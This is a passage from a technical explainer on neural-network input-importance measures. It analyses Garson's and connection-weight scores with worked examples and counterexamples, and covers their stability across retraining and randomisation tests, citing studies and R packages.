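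Ibrahim also proposed a modified version that multiplies each score by a partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables are related after removing the influence of others. With the correlations csiu copied, the shares become 5.9%, 76.3% and 17.8%. csiu could not tell which other variables Ibrahim had controlled for. More fundamentally, a correlation is a property of the data, so the modified score no longer describes the network alone. An input the network ignores would still score zero, but two inputs it uses equally could get different scores.

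### Garson's score and the missing output layer

Garson's score takes the absolute value of each path product and divides it by the total for the same hidden unit. This gives each input a share of each unit:

Q_ij = |w_ij · v_j| / Σ_k |w_kj · v_j|

One then adds up an input's shares over the hidden units and scales the results to sum to 100%. But every term in the fraction contains the same |v_j|, so it cancels:

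Q_ij = (|v_j| · |w_ij|) / (|v_j| · Σ_k |w_kj|) = |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj|

The hidden-to-output weights have no effect on the result. On Ibrahim's network the shares are

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Sum | Garson's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.093 | 0.267 | 0.020 | 0.335 | 0.715 | 17.9% |
| x2 | 0.718 | 0.379 | 0.773 | 0.419 | 2.290 | 57.2% |
| x3 | 0.188 | 0.354 | 0.207 | 0.246 | 0.995 | 24.9% |

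Each column adds up to 1, so h4 counts as much as h1, although its outgoing weight is less than a third as large. Almost half of x1's score comes from h4.

The inputs rank in the same order as before, but the order can change. In the earlier network of two tanh units, one unit had an outgoing weight of only 0.01, which made the sum of first-layer weights misleading. Garson's score also ranks the wrong input first in that network, giving 54% to x1 and 46% to x2. The connection-weight scores, 0.45 and 2.005, are much closer to the effects of 0.40 and 1.53 calculated earlier.

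Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, write Garson's formula with the output weights, use the same algebra to simplify it to a version without them, and warn that losing them could mislead. The warning is right, but the simplification does not cause this problem. The two formulas are equal for every network, so the output weights already had no effect on the score in the longer one.

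The same cancellation occurs wherever the path products are divided within each hidden unit. Kingston, Maier and Lambert describe these steps in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, as do Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021) in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting*. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* gives only the short version, which omits the output weights. The garson function in the R package NeuralNetTools (*R/NeuralNetTools_gar.R*) multiplies by the output weights and then divides them out again, so they affect its result only if one of them is exactly zero, which makes the code divide zero by zero.

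csiu's calculation cancels the output weights too, and it also leaves out the absolute values. This makes no difference on Ibrahim's network, where all the weights into a given unit have the same sign. If a unit had incoming weights of 5 and −4.9, however, their total would be 0.1 and the two shares would be 50 and −49.

v_j cancels when each path product is divided by the total for the same hidden unit. Kingston and colleagues also rank the hidden units, and for this they divide each path product by the total for the same input. The terms in that total have different values of v_j, so v_j does not cancel. On Ibrahim's network, this gives h1 to h4 scores of 50.3%, 14.5%, 25.6% and 9.6%.

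### Other formulas under the same name

A second version of Garson's score multiplies each share by the size of the unit's outgoing weight before adding up:

G_i = Σ_j |v_j| · |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj|

The results are again scaled to sum to 100%. This output-weighted version gives 12.4%, 64.9% and 22.7% on Ibrahim's network. Ding and colleagues call it a modified Garson's algorithm. They used it on a network that predicts how fast two enzymes remove the colour from a dye, and the ratio between the enzymes received 54.99% of the importance. Other papers present the output-weighted formula as Garson's own, including *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* and *Application of artificial neural network and dynamic adsorption models*. *Fatigue Factor Assessment and Life Prediction of Concrete* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022) also multiplies by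 the output weight.

*Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* prints this version with absolute values on the input-to-hidden weights but not on the output weights. Applied literally to Ibrahim's network, that formula gives −8.1% for x1, 94.9% for x2 and 13.2% for x3. The omission may be a misprint. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* has no output weights in its core formula. It multiplies each weight by its own sign, which gives the absolute value. As defined in the paper, the formula then sums over the inputs to a hidden unit, so it produces one number per hidden unit, not one per input.

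There is a third calculation in *R/variable-imp.R*, from the R package kindling. It adds up the absolute path products and scales them, with no division inside the hidden units:

T_i = Σ_j |w_ij · v_j|

All the path products in Ibrahim's network are positive, so this gives exactly the connection-weight shares:

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection-weight score | 9.8% | 69.0% | 21.2% |
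| Garson's score | 17.9% | 57.2% | 24.9% |
| Output-weighted Garson score | 12.4% | 64.9% | 22.7% |
| Sum of absolute path products | 9.8% | 69.0% | 21.2% |

kindling takes over the function name garson from NeuralNetTools. The same command therefore gives x2 a score of 57.2% or 69.0%, depending on which package built the network. kindling's bar chart for this function is also titled "Variable Importance (Olden Method)", which is the name of the connection-weight score.

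*NeuralSens* describes the connection-weight score as similar to Garson's, but with real values instead of absolute ones and without scaling the result. This description omits a third difference, which is that the connection-weight score doesn't divide within each hidden unit. In Garson's score, that division cancels the output weights.

Users can find out which formula their software applies by doubling one hidden-to-output weight and recomputing the scores. If the scores don't change, the formula doesn't account for the output layer. The network should have several inputs and hidden units, since with a single input every version of Garson's score is 100%.

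### What the signed sum approximates

The connection-weight score has a clearer justification than Garson's, because it resembles the earlier formula for the slope of the output:

∂y/∂x_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j · s′(a_j)

The score C_i is this sum without the factors s′(a_j). If all the hidden units are equally steep, with s′(a_j) = κ, the slope is κ · C_i, so the scores have the right signs and proportions. If the units differ in steepness, the score gives too much weight to routes through flat units.

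Suppose that Ibrahim's network has logistic units with zero biases. When all the inputs are zero, every unit is at the middle of its curve, where the slope is 0.25, so the slopes of the output are exactly a quarter of the scores. They change a great deal as x2 rises and the other two inputs stay at zero:

| Value of x2 | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 | Slope in x3 | Shares of x1, x2 and x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
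| 0 | 2.24 | 15.82 | 4.86 | 10%, 69%, 21% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 27%, 43%, 30% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 30%, 40%, 30% |

At x2 = 1, h1 and h3 are saturated, so the large path products through them hardly matter, but the connection-weight scores are the same for every value of x2.

A large bias can saturate a unit even when the inputs are small. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights*, the help page for the score in NeuralNetTools, has an example with two inputs and two hidden units. The first hidden unit has a bias of 13.12, incoming weights of 1.49 and 0.16, and an outgoing weight of −0.52. The second has a bias of −0.11, incoming weights of −0.19 and −0.16, and an outgoing weight of 0.81. The connection-weight scores are −0.93 and −0.21, so the first input appears 4.4 times as important as the second. But if the units are logistic and the inputs are near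 zero, the first unit's slope is about two millionths. The output's slopes with respect to the two inputs are then −0.038 and −0.032, a ratio of only 1.2.

For networks with direct connections from the inputs to the output, the function adds the direct weight to the sum of path products. The same help page advises caution because the original method did not include this step. Another reason for caution is that a direct weight enters the slope in full, while each path product is multiplied by s′(a_j), which is at most 0.25 for a logistic unit. A direct weight of 1 therefore affects the output at least four times as much as a path product of 1, yet the two count equally in the score.

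Given the data, one can repair much of this by averaging the slope over all the cases:

mean slope in x_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j · mean(s′(a_j))

For a ReLU unit, mean(s′(a_j)) is the share of cases in which the unit is on. The corrected score takes little computation, and it reflects the biases because they affect how often each unit is on or saturated.

For Ibrahim's network, this again requires assumptions about the data. With logistic units, zero biases and independent standard normal inputs, the mean slopes are 0.85, 4.32 and 1.53, or 12.8%, 64.4% and 22.8% of their total. These shares are much closer to the output-weighted Garson score than to the connection-weight score.

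The two scores match because both scale down large incoming weights. When a logistic unit has large incoming weights, its activation is almost a step from 0 to 1. Making the weights larger still sharpens the step, but the activation can't rise by more than 1. The unit's mean slope is roughly 0.4/σ_j, where σ_j is the standard deviation of its pre-activation. The mean slope formula therefore in effect divides each unit's incoming weights by σ_j. The output-weighted Garson score divides them by their absolute sum, which tends to be large for the same units. The match depends on the units' thresholds being near the middle of the data and on routes not opposing each other. With a bias like the 13.12 above, Garson's formula would still count the saturated unit in full.

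### Two networks that path products cannot tell apart

Averaging the slopes needs data, and it is tempting to look for a cleverer formula that needs only the path products. No such formula can work in general. Consider two networks, each with one input, two ReLU units and no biases:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x) = 0

In the first network, the incoming weights are 1 and −1 and the outgoing weights are both 1. In the second, the incoming weights are both 1 and the outgoing weights are 1 and −1. The path products are 1 and −1 in both, yet x determines the first network's output and never affects the second network's output. Any score calculated from the path products alone must give x the same importance in both networks, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

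To see how the scores behave with a competing input, add a term 0.5 · max(0, x2) to each network and call the original input x1:

| | y = \|x1\| + 0.5 · max(0, x2) | y = 0.5 · max(0, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Connection-weight scores of x1 and x2 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Garson's scores | 67% and 33% | 67% and 33% |
| Output-weighted Garson scores | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Sums of absolute path products | 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 |

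The connection-weight score is correct for the second network but fails to detect any effect of x1 in the first. The other three scores rank x1 first in both networks, although it has no effect in the second.

The usual argument for keeping the signs is that routes with opposite signs should cancel. R Documentation lists this as an advantage of the connection-weight score and says Garson's score may mislead. Kingston and colleagues likewise hold that opposing routes should reduce an input's importance. That is correct if the routes operate at the same time, as they do in the second network. In the first, one unit is on when x1 is positive and the other when it is negative, so the routes never operate together and cannot cancel.

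The weights distinguish the two networks, because the two incoming weights have opposite signs in one network and the same sign in the other. Multiplying the layers together loses this information. Averaging the signed slopes does not recover it if x1 is positive as often as negative, since the slopes of 1 and −1 in the first network average to zero. Averaging the absolute values of the slopes gives 1 for the first network and 0 for the second.

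Without biases, two tanh units with the same weights would output zero in both networks, because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). Tanh units with biases have a similar problem. In the earlier example, the pair of units that picks out the circle of middle brightness has path products of 10 and −10 from the brightness, which sum to zero even though the brightness decides the class.

An input whose effect rises and then falls does not always score near zero. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, decolorisation was fastest with one part of the dye-removing enzyme to five parts of the other, and it slowed when the ratio moved either way. The enzyme ratio still ranked first in their connection-weight scores and in the output-weighted Garson score. In a trained network, an input's positive and negative path products may not fully cancel.

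### Which changes each score survives

The counterexample shows that no score based on path products is perfect, but a useful score should at least stay the same when someone rewrites the network without changing what it computes.

| Score | Flipping a tanh or logistic unit | Rescaling a ReLU unit | Splitting a unit into copies | Changing an input's unit of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute first-layer weights | Yes | No | No | Only with corrected weights |
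| Connection-weight score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with corrected weights |
| Sum of absolute path products | Yes | Yes | If the copies' outgoing weights share a sign | Only with corrected weights |
| Garson's score | Yes | Yes | No | Only with corrected weights |
| Output-weighted Garson score | Yes | No | If the copies' outgoing weights share a sign | Only with corrected weights |

"Yes" means that the score stays the same. Corrected weights are the input-to-hidden weights multiplied by the standard deviations of their inputs.

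The output-weighted Garson score fails for ReLU units because v_j is outside the fraction. Suppose one unit has incoming weights 3 and 1, another has 1 and 2, and both have an outgoing weight of 1. The two inputs then score 54% and 46%. Dividing the second unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 changes the scores to 37% and 63%, which reverses the ranking. The connection-weight scores are 4 and 3 in both cases.

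Rescaling does not change Garson's scores, but splitting a hidden unit into copies can, because each copy counts as a whole unit. If we split h4 in Ibrahim's network into five copies, each with a fifth of the original outgoing weight, the network's predictions stay the same. Garson's scores for x1, x2 and x3 change from 17.9%, 57.2% and 24.9% to 25.7%, 49.6% and 24.7%, which puts x1 ahead of x3. Training does not usually produce exact copies, but a network with more hidden units than it needs may have several that do nearly the same thing.

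So neither version of Garson's score is reliable for ReLU networks. The version that ignores the output layer can give a nearly useless unit as much influence as the most active one, and the version that includes it depends on an arbitrary scale. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes used the version without the output layer, alongside the connection-weight score, on a ReLU network that forecasts radon levels in an underground laboratory from the previous 12 weeks. Both scores ranked the most recent week first, but the connection-weight scores fell more steeply for earlier weeks. If many of the network's 55 units are weak, Garson's score would tend to shrink the differences between weeks, because it counts a weak unit as much as a strong one.

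A score for a classifier should also survive the softmax shift described earlier, which adds the same number to a hidden unit's outgoing weights for every class. The connection-weight score for a single class does not, so it is better to compare two classes A and B:

Σ_j w_ij · (v_jA − v_jB)

For networks with several outputs, *R/variable-imp.R* averages the connection-weight scores over all of them. This is a poor choice with softmax, because it replaces each unit's outgoing weights with their mean, which has no effect on the probabilities. If each unit's outgoing weights average zero, as weight decay favours, every input scores zero. The file's example, a classifier for three species of iris, is the kind of network where this would matter.

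### More than one hidden layer

The connection-weight score extends to deeper networks by multiplying all the weights along each route and adding up the routes. It is easiest to work backwards from the output. The score of a unit in the last hidden layer is its outgoing weight, and the score of any earlier unit or input is

R_i = Σ_j w_ij · R_j

where j runs over the units in the next layer. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* gives the method in this form, and it amounts to multiplying the weight matrices together.

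For example, take a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and no biases:

| | To h1 | To h2 | | To g1 | To g2 | | To output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From x1 | 1 | 2 | From h1 | 1 | −1 | From g1 | 1 |
| From x2 | 3 | 1 | From h2 | 2 | 1 | From g2 | 2 |

The scores of g1 and g2 are 1 and 2. The score of h1 is 1 · 1 + (−1) · 2 = −1, and the score of h2 is 2 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 4. The scores of the inputs are therefore 1 · (−1) + 2 · 4 = 7 and 3 · (−1) + 1 · 4 = 1.

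At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, all four units are on, and the slopes of the output are exactly 7 and 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, g2 has a pre-activation of −4 + 3 = −1, so it switches off. Both slopes are then 5, so the inputs matter equally. Switching off a second-layer unit removes every route through it, including those from first-layer units that are still on.

In general, the slope contains one factor s′ for each hidden layer on a route, and the score leaves out all of these factors. If half of the ReLU units in each layer are on, independently of one another, then half of the routes are open in a network with one hidden layer, an eighth with three, and about 3% with five. The score adds up all the routes, open or closed. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* notes that many importance measures designed for very shallow networks work badly or not at all in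 deeper ones.

Saturation also builds up with depth. In a chain of single tanh units without biases, where every weight into a unit is 2 and the last outgoing weight is 1, the input's score is 2 with one hidden layer, 4 with two and 8 with three. Yet raising the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.96 in all three cases.

Depth also weakens the guarantee in the table above. The deeper score still stays the same under flips and rescaling, because the changes cancel along each path. But the second-layer ReLU unit described earlier never switches on, so changing its weight of −3 to −300 makes some path products a hundred times larger without changing any prediction.

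In *An Explainable Deep Learning-based Prognostic Model for Rotating Machinery*, Lee, Azarian and Pecht (2020) use the layer-by-layer formula on a network that estimates how long a bearing will last. They recommend the formula only for networks with few layers, because it omits the activation functions. They therefore made their own network as shallow as they could without losing too much accuracy, and applied the score to four features that a separate network had extracted from the vibrations.

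Gedeon's method of 1997 avoids long products by using only the weights from the inputs to the first two hidden layers. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* gives simplicity and speed as the reasons, but notes that the method can still be slow for large networks. Leaving out the later weights brings back the weakness of first-layer sums, since a large weight may lead to a unit that has little effect on the output.

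Garson's score has no agreed extension to networks with more than one hidden layer. The garson function in NeuralNetTools stops with an error on such networks. Instead, kindling multiplies the absolute values of all the weight matrices, which counts every route as if it pushed the output in the same direction. In the example with two hidden layers, this gives x1 a score of 11 and x2 a score of 13, so x2 ranks first. But their signed scores are 7 and 1, and x2 is not the steeper input at either of the two points above.

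## Checking a ranking by retraining and by shuffling the targets

A score describes one trained network. A second network trained on the same data from different random starting weights may predict just as well but rank the inputs differently. Part of any ranking is therefore due to chance in training. Retraining the network many times shows how large that part is, and training it on shuffled targets shows what scores arise when the inputs have no real relation to the targets.

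### Why equally good networks have different weights

The error usually has many minima, points where no small change to the weights would lower it, so where training ends depends on the random starting weights. *An introduction to artificial neural networks* (Bailer-Jones, Gupta and Singh, 2001) warns that many of these minima can have about the same error but weights that give conflicting indications of which inputs are relevant.

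This matters much less for prediction. Bailer-Jones and colleagues averaged the outputs of ten networks that classify stars by their spectra, on a scale of 57 types. The networks' classifications of the same star differed by about 0.41 types on average, much less than the root-mean-square error against the catalogue, which was 1.35 types.

A shortage of data makes the weights even less certain. Bailer-Jones and colleagues cite a network with about 18,000 weights and biases that was trained on only 55 spectra but had a reasonably small error on test data. They suspect that many of its weights hardly moved from their small starting values. They add that correlated inputs, which are common in stellar spectra, make it more likely that different weights will fit equally well.

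### Two identical inputs

The effect of correlation is easiest to see when two inputs, x1 and x2, are always equal, like the two thermometers in the earlier example. Their joint contribution to a hidden unit's pre-activation is

w_1j · x1 + w_2j · x2 = (w_1j + w_2j) · x1

The data determine only the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1 and 1 fit exactly as well as 2 and 0, or 7 and −5.

In ordinary training, the starting weights decide how the sum divides. Identical inputs receive identical corrections to their weights into each hidden unit, so the difference between the weights never changes. Suppose training brings the sum to 2, and a third input, unrelated to the other two, gets a weight of 1.1:

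| | Run 1 | Run 2 | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of x1 and x2 | 0.3 and −0.1 | −0.3 and 0.2 | Any |
| Final weight of x1 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Final weight of x2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Final weight of x3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Input with the largest weight | x1 | x2 | x3 |

For the last column, we assume that weight decay has run long enough to remove the difference between the weights on x1 and x2, and we ignore its small effect on the other weights. Weight decay moves the two weights towards an equal split because that has the smallest sum of squares. All three networks make the same predictions, but a different input ranks first in each.

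Averaging over many runs would also give x1 and x2 about 1 each, so x3 would again come first. The average is stable, but it splits the score for one measurement between two inputs. With ten copies, each would get only 0.2. It is safer to add up the signed scores of inputs that measure nearly the same thing and rank the group. In all three networks the group's total is 2, well above x3's score.

Real inputs are rarely identical, but a strong correlation has a similar effect. Suppose x1 and x2 are standardised and have a correlation of ρ. Moving an amount t of weight from x2 to x1 changes the pre-activation by t · (x1 − x2), which has a standard deviation of

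t · √(2 · (1 − ρ))

For t = 1, this is 1.41 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.45 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.14 when ρ is 0.99. The more closely two inputs are correlated, the less the error rises when weight moves between them, and the more their scores can vary from run to run.

### Fifty networks for one bus survey

To deal with this variation, de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, used sets of networks instead of a single one. Their data came from 858 bus passengers in Granada, who rated 12 aspects of the service and its overall quality from 0 to 10. They tried every hidden layer size from 1 to 30 logistic units and trained each architecture 50 times from different starting weights, giving 1,500 networks. The architecture with six hidden units had the lowest average error.

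They then computed four measures of importance for each of the 50 networks with six hidden units. The first was the connection-weight score, and the second used the slopes of the output. The third, the profile measure, moved one input across its range, and the fourth, the perturbation measure, added noise to one input at a time.

The results varied widely from run to run. With the connection-weight score, and especially with the slopes, almost any rating could score anywhere from 0% to 100%. The profile and perturbation measures were somewhat steadier. Bus frequency, for example, always scored above 70% on the profile measure and above 55% on the perturbation measure.

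Averaging over the 50 networks gave four similar rankings:

| Rating | Connection weights | Profile | Perturbation | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed | 75.98 | 77.72 | 63.60 | 72.90 |
| Information | 66.68 | 64.15 | 42.88 | 71.01 |
| Proximity | 55.49 | 60.24 | 23.28 | 58.30 |
| Safety | 51.38 | 53.28 | 32.92 | 48.08 |
| Punctuality | 51.35 | 54.45 | 32.92 | 64.13 |
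| Courtesy | 47.81 | 48.59 | 30.33 | 60.67 |
| Temperature | 36.65 | 38.44 | 22.27 | 49.05 |
| Space | 36.45 | 27.22 | 14.51 | 43.35 |
| Fare | 31.98 | 36.40 | 17.90 | 45.43 |
| Cleanliness | 27.39 | 3.36 | 7.12 | 44.01 |
| Accessibility | 14.56 | 17.34 | 7.58 | 37.41 |

All four measures rank frequency first, speed second and information third. The rank correlation, which is 1 for two identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is between 0.90 and 0.98 for every pair of columns. The connection-weight and profile columns agree most closely.

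The measures agree much less on percentages than on ranks. Cleanliness scores 3% on the profile measure, 27% on connection weights and 44% on slopes. De Oña and Garrido regard this as the main weakness of their approach and leave an expert to choose the most plausible measure. This is a limitation because an expert who picks the numbers closest to what they expected will learn little from them.

### Agreement and accuracy

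If the runs are independent, the average of 50 scores varies about a seventh as much as a single score. For example, if a score has a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, the average has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The gap of 0.03 points between safety and punctuality in the connection-weight column would then be too small to rank one above the other, and even proximity's lead of about four points over both would be doubtful.

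Averaging cannot remove an error that is the same in every run. For example, the connection-weight score of x1 is zero in the earlier network that computes |x1|. If every training run found that solution, the average would also be zero, and no variation between runs would reveal the error. The 50 networks in the bus study were also trained on the same survey, so averaging them does not reduce the error from surveying these particular 858 passengers. Measuring that error would require retraining on resampled data.

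The agreement between the four measures is therefore mainly evidence of lower variance. It also gives some support to the ranking, because the measures work differently and could have disagreed even after averaging. But they all describe the same networks and could share the same mistake.

De Oña and Garrido also cite outside evidence, saying that all their measures rank frequency, speed, punctuality and proximity as most important, in line with earlier studies that used other techniques. The table only partly supports this, because information comes third in every column, ahead of punctuality and proximity, and proximity falls to seventh on the perturbation measure.

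Anyone who averages signed scores across runs should do so before taking absolute values. Suppose a useless input's score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The average of its signed scores over 50 runs will probably lie within 0.3 of zero, but the average of their absolute values will be about 0.8, and adding more runs won't bring it closer to zero.

### Averaging the networks instead of the scores

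One can also average the networks' predictions and then score the combined model. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, compare the two approaches. One of their measures is the rise in error when the analyst retrains the model without an input. They define its true value as the one that the best possible predictor would give. For squared error, they derive

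error of the combined model's score ≈ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B) · error of the averaged score

where B is the number of models and ρ is now the correlation between their predictions. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, combining the predictions first leaves 55% of the error. The formula requires any error that all the models share to be equally large with and without the input, because combining models cannot remove shared errors.

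Paillard and colleagues tested networks with three hidden layers on simulated data with 20 inputs. Scoring the combined model consistently gave more accurate importance values than averaging the scores, and it separated relevant from irrelevant inputs better. Averaging sometimes reduced variance more but left a large bias. The two approaches gave nearly the same results for measures that shuffle an input without retraining.

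They did not test weight-based scores, but for the connection-weight score one can work out the answer. If the outputs are linear, B networks side by side form one wide network whose output is the average prediction, provided that every outgoing weight and output bias is divided by B. Its connection-weight score is

Σ_b Σ_j w_ij^(b) · v_j^(b) / B = (1/B) · Σ_b C_i^(b)

where b numbers the networks. This is just the average of the separate scores. The combined network may predict better than its members, but the connection-weight score gains nothing from the improvement.

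### How stable rankings are in other studies

The instability also affects scores that are not computed from weights. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) studied SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide each prediction among the inputs. Their networks classified human lung cells by influenza infection, using measurements of proteins, fats and other molecules. The researchers trained ten networks per setting, with random starting weights and dropout.

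The eight molecules with the best average ranks sometimes fell to the middle of the list. Other molecules ranked low in most runs but occasionally came near the top, so someone who trained only one network could have mistaken them for important. Reordering or rescaling hidden units does not change SHAP values, so most of this variation probably arises because the networks compute different functions. Claborne and colleagues advise scoring several training runs and inspecting the spread.

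Other results range from no agreement to close agreement. *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* (2022) reports that importance scores were uncorrelated across five training runs on each of two data sets. Averaging each run's scores over its training epochs increased the agreement. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.909 between SHAP rankings from networks with different random seeds on elite football data, and 0.990 for random forests.

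Two rankings can differ considerably even when their rank correlation is 0.9. In the bus table, the connection-weight and slope columns have a correlation of 0.90, yet safety is fifth in one and eighth in the other. No general figure exists for how stable a ranking is, so each analyst has to measure it by retraining the network.

*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) proposes measuring an input's importance in every model that fits the data well, and repeating this on resampled data. The resulting distribution shows whether the input is always important or only in some good models. Paillard and colleagues note that researchers have done this only for simple classes of model. A few dozen training runs of a neural network give only a sample of the good models.

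Hidden units have to be matched between runs before they can be compared. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matches them for autoencoders in which only a few hidden units are active at a time. With 512 hidden units, 91.8% had a match in an autoencoder trained from another seed. With 32,768 units, only 54.5% did, although the larger autoencoder also allowed twice as many units to be active at once. A unit without a match may still be useful in its own network, but its importance cannot be averaged over runs.

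### The randomisation test

Retraining shows how much a score varies, but not how large it would be if the inputs had no bearing on the target. Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the "black box"*, introduced a randomisation test for this purpose. In the variation that Kingston and colleagues used, the steps are:

1. Train a network on the real data from random starting weights, and record each input's connection-weight score.
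2. Shuffle the target values among the cases, leaving the inputs as they are.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and record its scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Keep an input if its real score exceeds 95% of its own shuffled scores.
6. Remove the other inputs and start again, until every remaining input passes.

Kingston and colleagues tested hidden units in the same way, using the units' shares of the path products. They removed units that failed.

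The comparison in step 5 has to allow for negative scores. An input that strongly lowers the output has a large negative score, which would never exceed 95% of the scores from shuffled targets. Kingston and colleagues do not mention this, but they must have allowed for it somehow, since their test kept two inputs with negative effects. The simplest solution is to compare absolute values.

The shuffling test checks whether a score is larger than one would expect if the target were unrelated to all the inputs. It does not check whether a particular input adds anything to the others, because shuffling breaks the target's relation to every input at once. A useless input can therefore pass if the other inputs are useful. Suppose such an input has a weight of 0.1 into a hidden unit, left over from initialization. Training on the real targets might raise that unit's outgoing weight to 5, giving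 a path product of 0.5. On shuffled targets, the outgoing weight might stay near 0.3 because there is little to learn, giving a path product of only 0.03.

The shuffling test can also miss a useful input. A network with many hidden units can memorise shuffled targets, and its weights may become large in the process. The shuffled scores then spread out, and the useful input's score may not exceed them.

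Testing many inputs also makes false positives more likely. Even if each useless input had exactly a 5% chance of passing at the 95% level, the chance that at least one of 12 passed would be 46%, assuming independent results.

Horel and Giesecke (2020), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, developed a test for individual inputs of a network with one hidden layer. The test uses the slopes of the output with respect to the input being tested. Under certain technical conditions, theory gives the distribution to compare these slopes with, so the test doesn't require training on shuffled targets.

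### A time series with known coefficients

Kingston and colleagues tried the randomisation test on data for which they knew the right answer. They generated a series from the formula

x_t = 0.3 · x_(t−1) − 0.6 · x_(t−4) − 0.5 · x_(t−9) + noise

Each value in the series depends only on the values one, four and nine steps earlier, known as lags 1, 4 and 9. The network started with five hidden units and took lags 1 to 15 as inputs, 12 of which were unnecessary.

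They compared the procedure's final network, which had three inputs and no hidden layer, with the network from the end of the first round, which had all 15 inputs and two hidden units.

| | True coefficient | Score with 3 inputs | Score with 15 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| Lag 4 | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| Lag 9 | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| Lag 12 | 0 | Not included | 3.498 |
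| Lag 13 | 0 | Not included | 3.530 |
| Ten other lags, ignoring signs | 0 | Not included | 0.191 to 0.469 |
| Root-mean-square error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

The larger network's two largest scores belonged to irrelevant inputs, but its error was slightly lower, so someone choosing between the networks by error alone would have picked it. Kingston and colleagues conclude that the larger network learned the wrong relationship, and that this could be seen from its weights but not from its error.

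It seems at least as likely that the larger network was nearly right and the score overstated the effects of lags 12 and 13. Plots of the two networks' outputs reportedly almost coincided. If these lags really had effects of about 3.5 each, the larger network's predictions would have been far from those of the correct one. The large path products probably run through a hidden unit that was saturated for most of the data, so the score counts them in full although they hardly affected the output. We cannot be sure without knowing the biases.

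Apart from lags 12 and 13, the larger network's scores are informative. The three relevant lags have larger scores than the other ten, and their scores have the right signs and are in the right order.

The test eventually kept the correct lags, 1, 4 and 9, and removed all the hidden units, which is right because the formula is linear. This took seven rounds with backpropagation and four with a search method that starts from many points at once. The final scores were 0.27, −0.69 and −0.57 with backpropagation, and 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56 with the search method.

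The first round was much less successful, since it removed none of the 12 irrelevant inputs. If each had only a 5% chance of passing, this would be practically impossible. Kingston and colleagues may have removed hidden units before they removed any inputs. If they did not, the first round shows that useless inputs can pass easily when useful ones are present.

The final success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a network without hidden units is close to a linear regression, where reading the weights works anyway. The experiment does not show that the test would find the right inputs in a problem that needs a hidden layer.

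### Comparing the chosen inputs with random ones

In *Null-model Validation of MLP Input Contribution Analysis in Ecology*, Watts and Worner (2006) tested whether the top inputs in a ranking were better than inputs picked at random. They wanted to predict where four insect pests had become established, using 135 climate variables for 459 regions. For each species, they trained 1,000 networks on different random selections of the data and ranked the variables by their average connection-weight scores.

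They then took variables from the top of the ranking until these made up 10% of the total absolute score, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. Reaching 10% took four or five variables, and reaching 50% took between 31 and 35. At each level they trained new networks on the top-ranked variables and others on the same number of variables picked at random. The top-ranked variables gave significantly higher accuracy in all 36 comparisons.

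This is good evidence that the ranking as a whole is better than chance, at least for fitting the data. Watts and Worner measured accuracy on the training data because they were interested in how the inputs affected learning. They had also ranked the variables using the 80% of regions that the training data came from. A variable that happened to match the noise in those regions could therefore rank high and then appear to deserve its rank. Accuracy on the 20% of regions they had set aside would have been a stricter test.

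They also conclude that the variables identified as significant "can be considered to be significant with some confidence". The comparison does not support this for individual variables. Suppose only 10 of the 135 variables are useful. A random set of five contains 0.37 useful variables on average, so a chosen set with two useful variables and three useless ones would usually do much better than a random one. To find out which of the five matter, one would have to remove them one at a time and retrain.

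## Comparing weight scores with the network's behaviour and with known answers

Anyone who has a network's weights can usually run the network too. Changing an input and observing the output shows what the input does more directly than multiplying weights, and can be used to check the weight scores. But measures based on changing inputs have their own faults, and they do not all measure the same kind of importance.

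### Slopes over the data

The slope formula gives one number for each input in each case. *NeuralSens* condenses these into a mean, a standard deviation and a root mean square (RMS):

mean_i = (1/N) · Σ_n S_in

RMS_i = √((1/N) · Σ_n S_in²)

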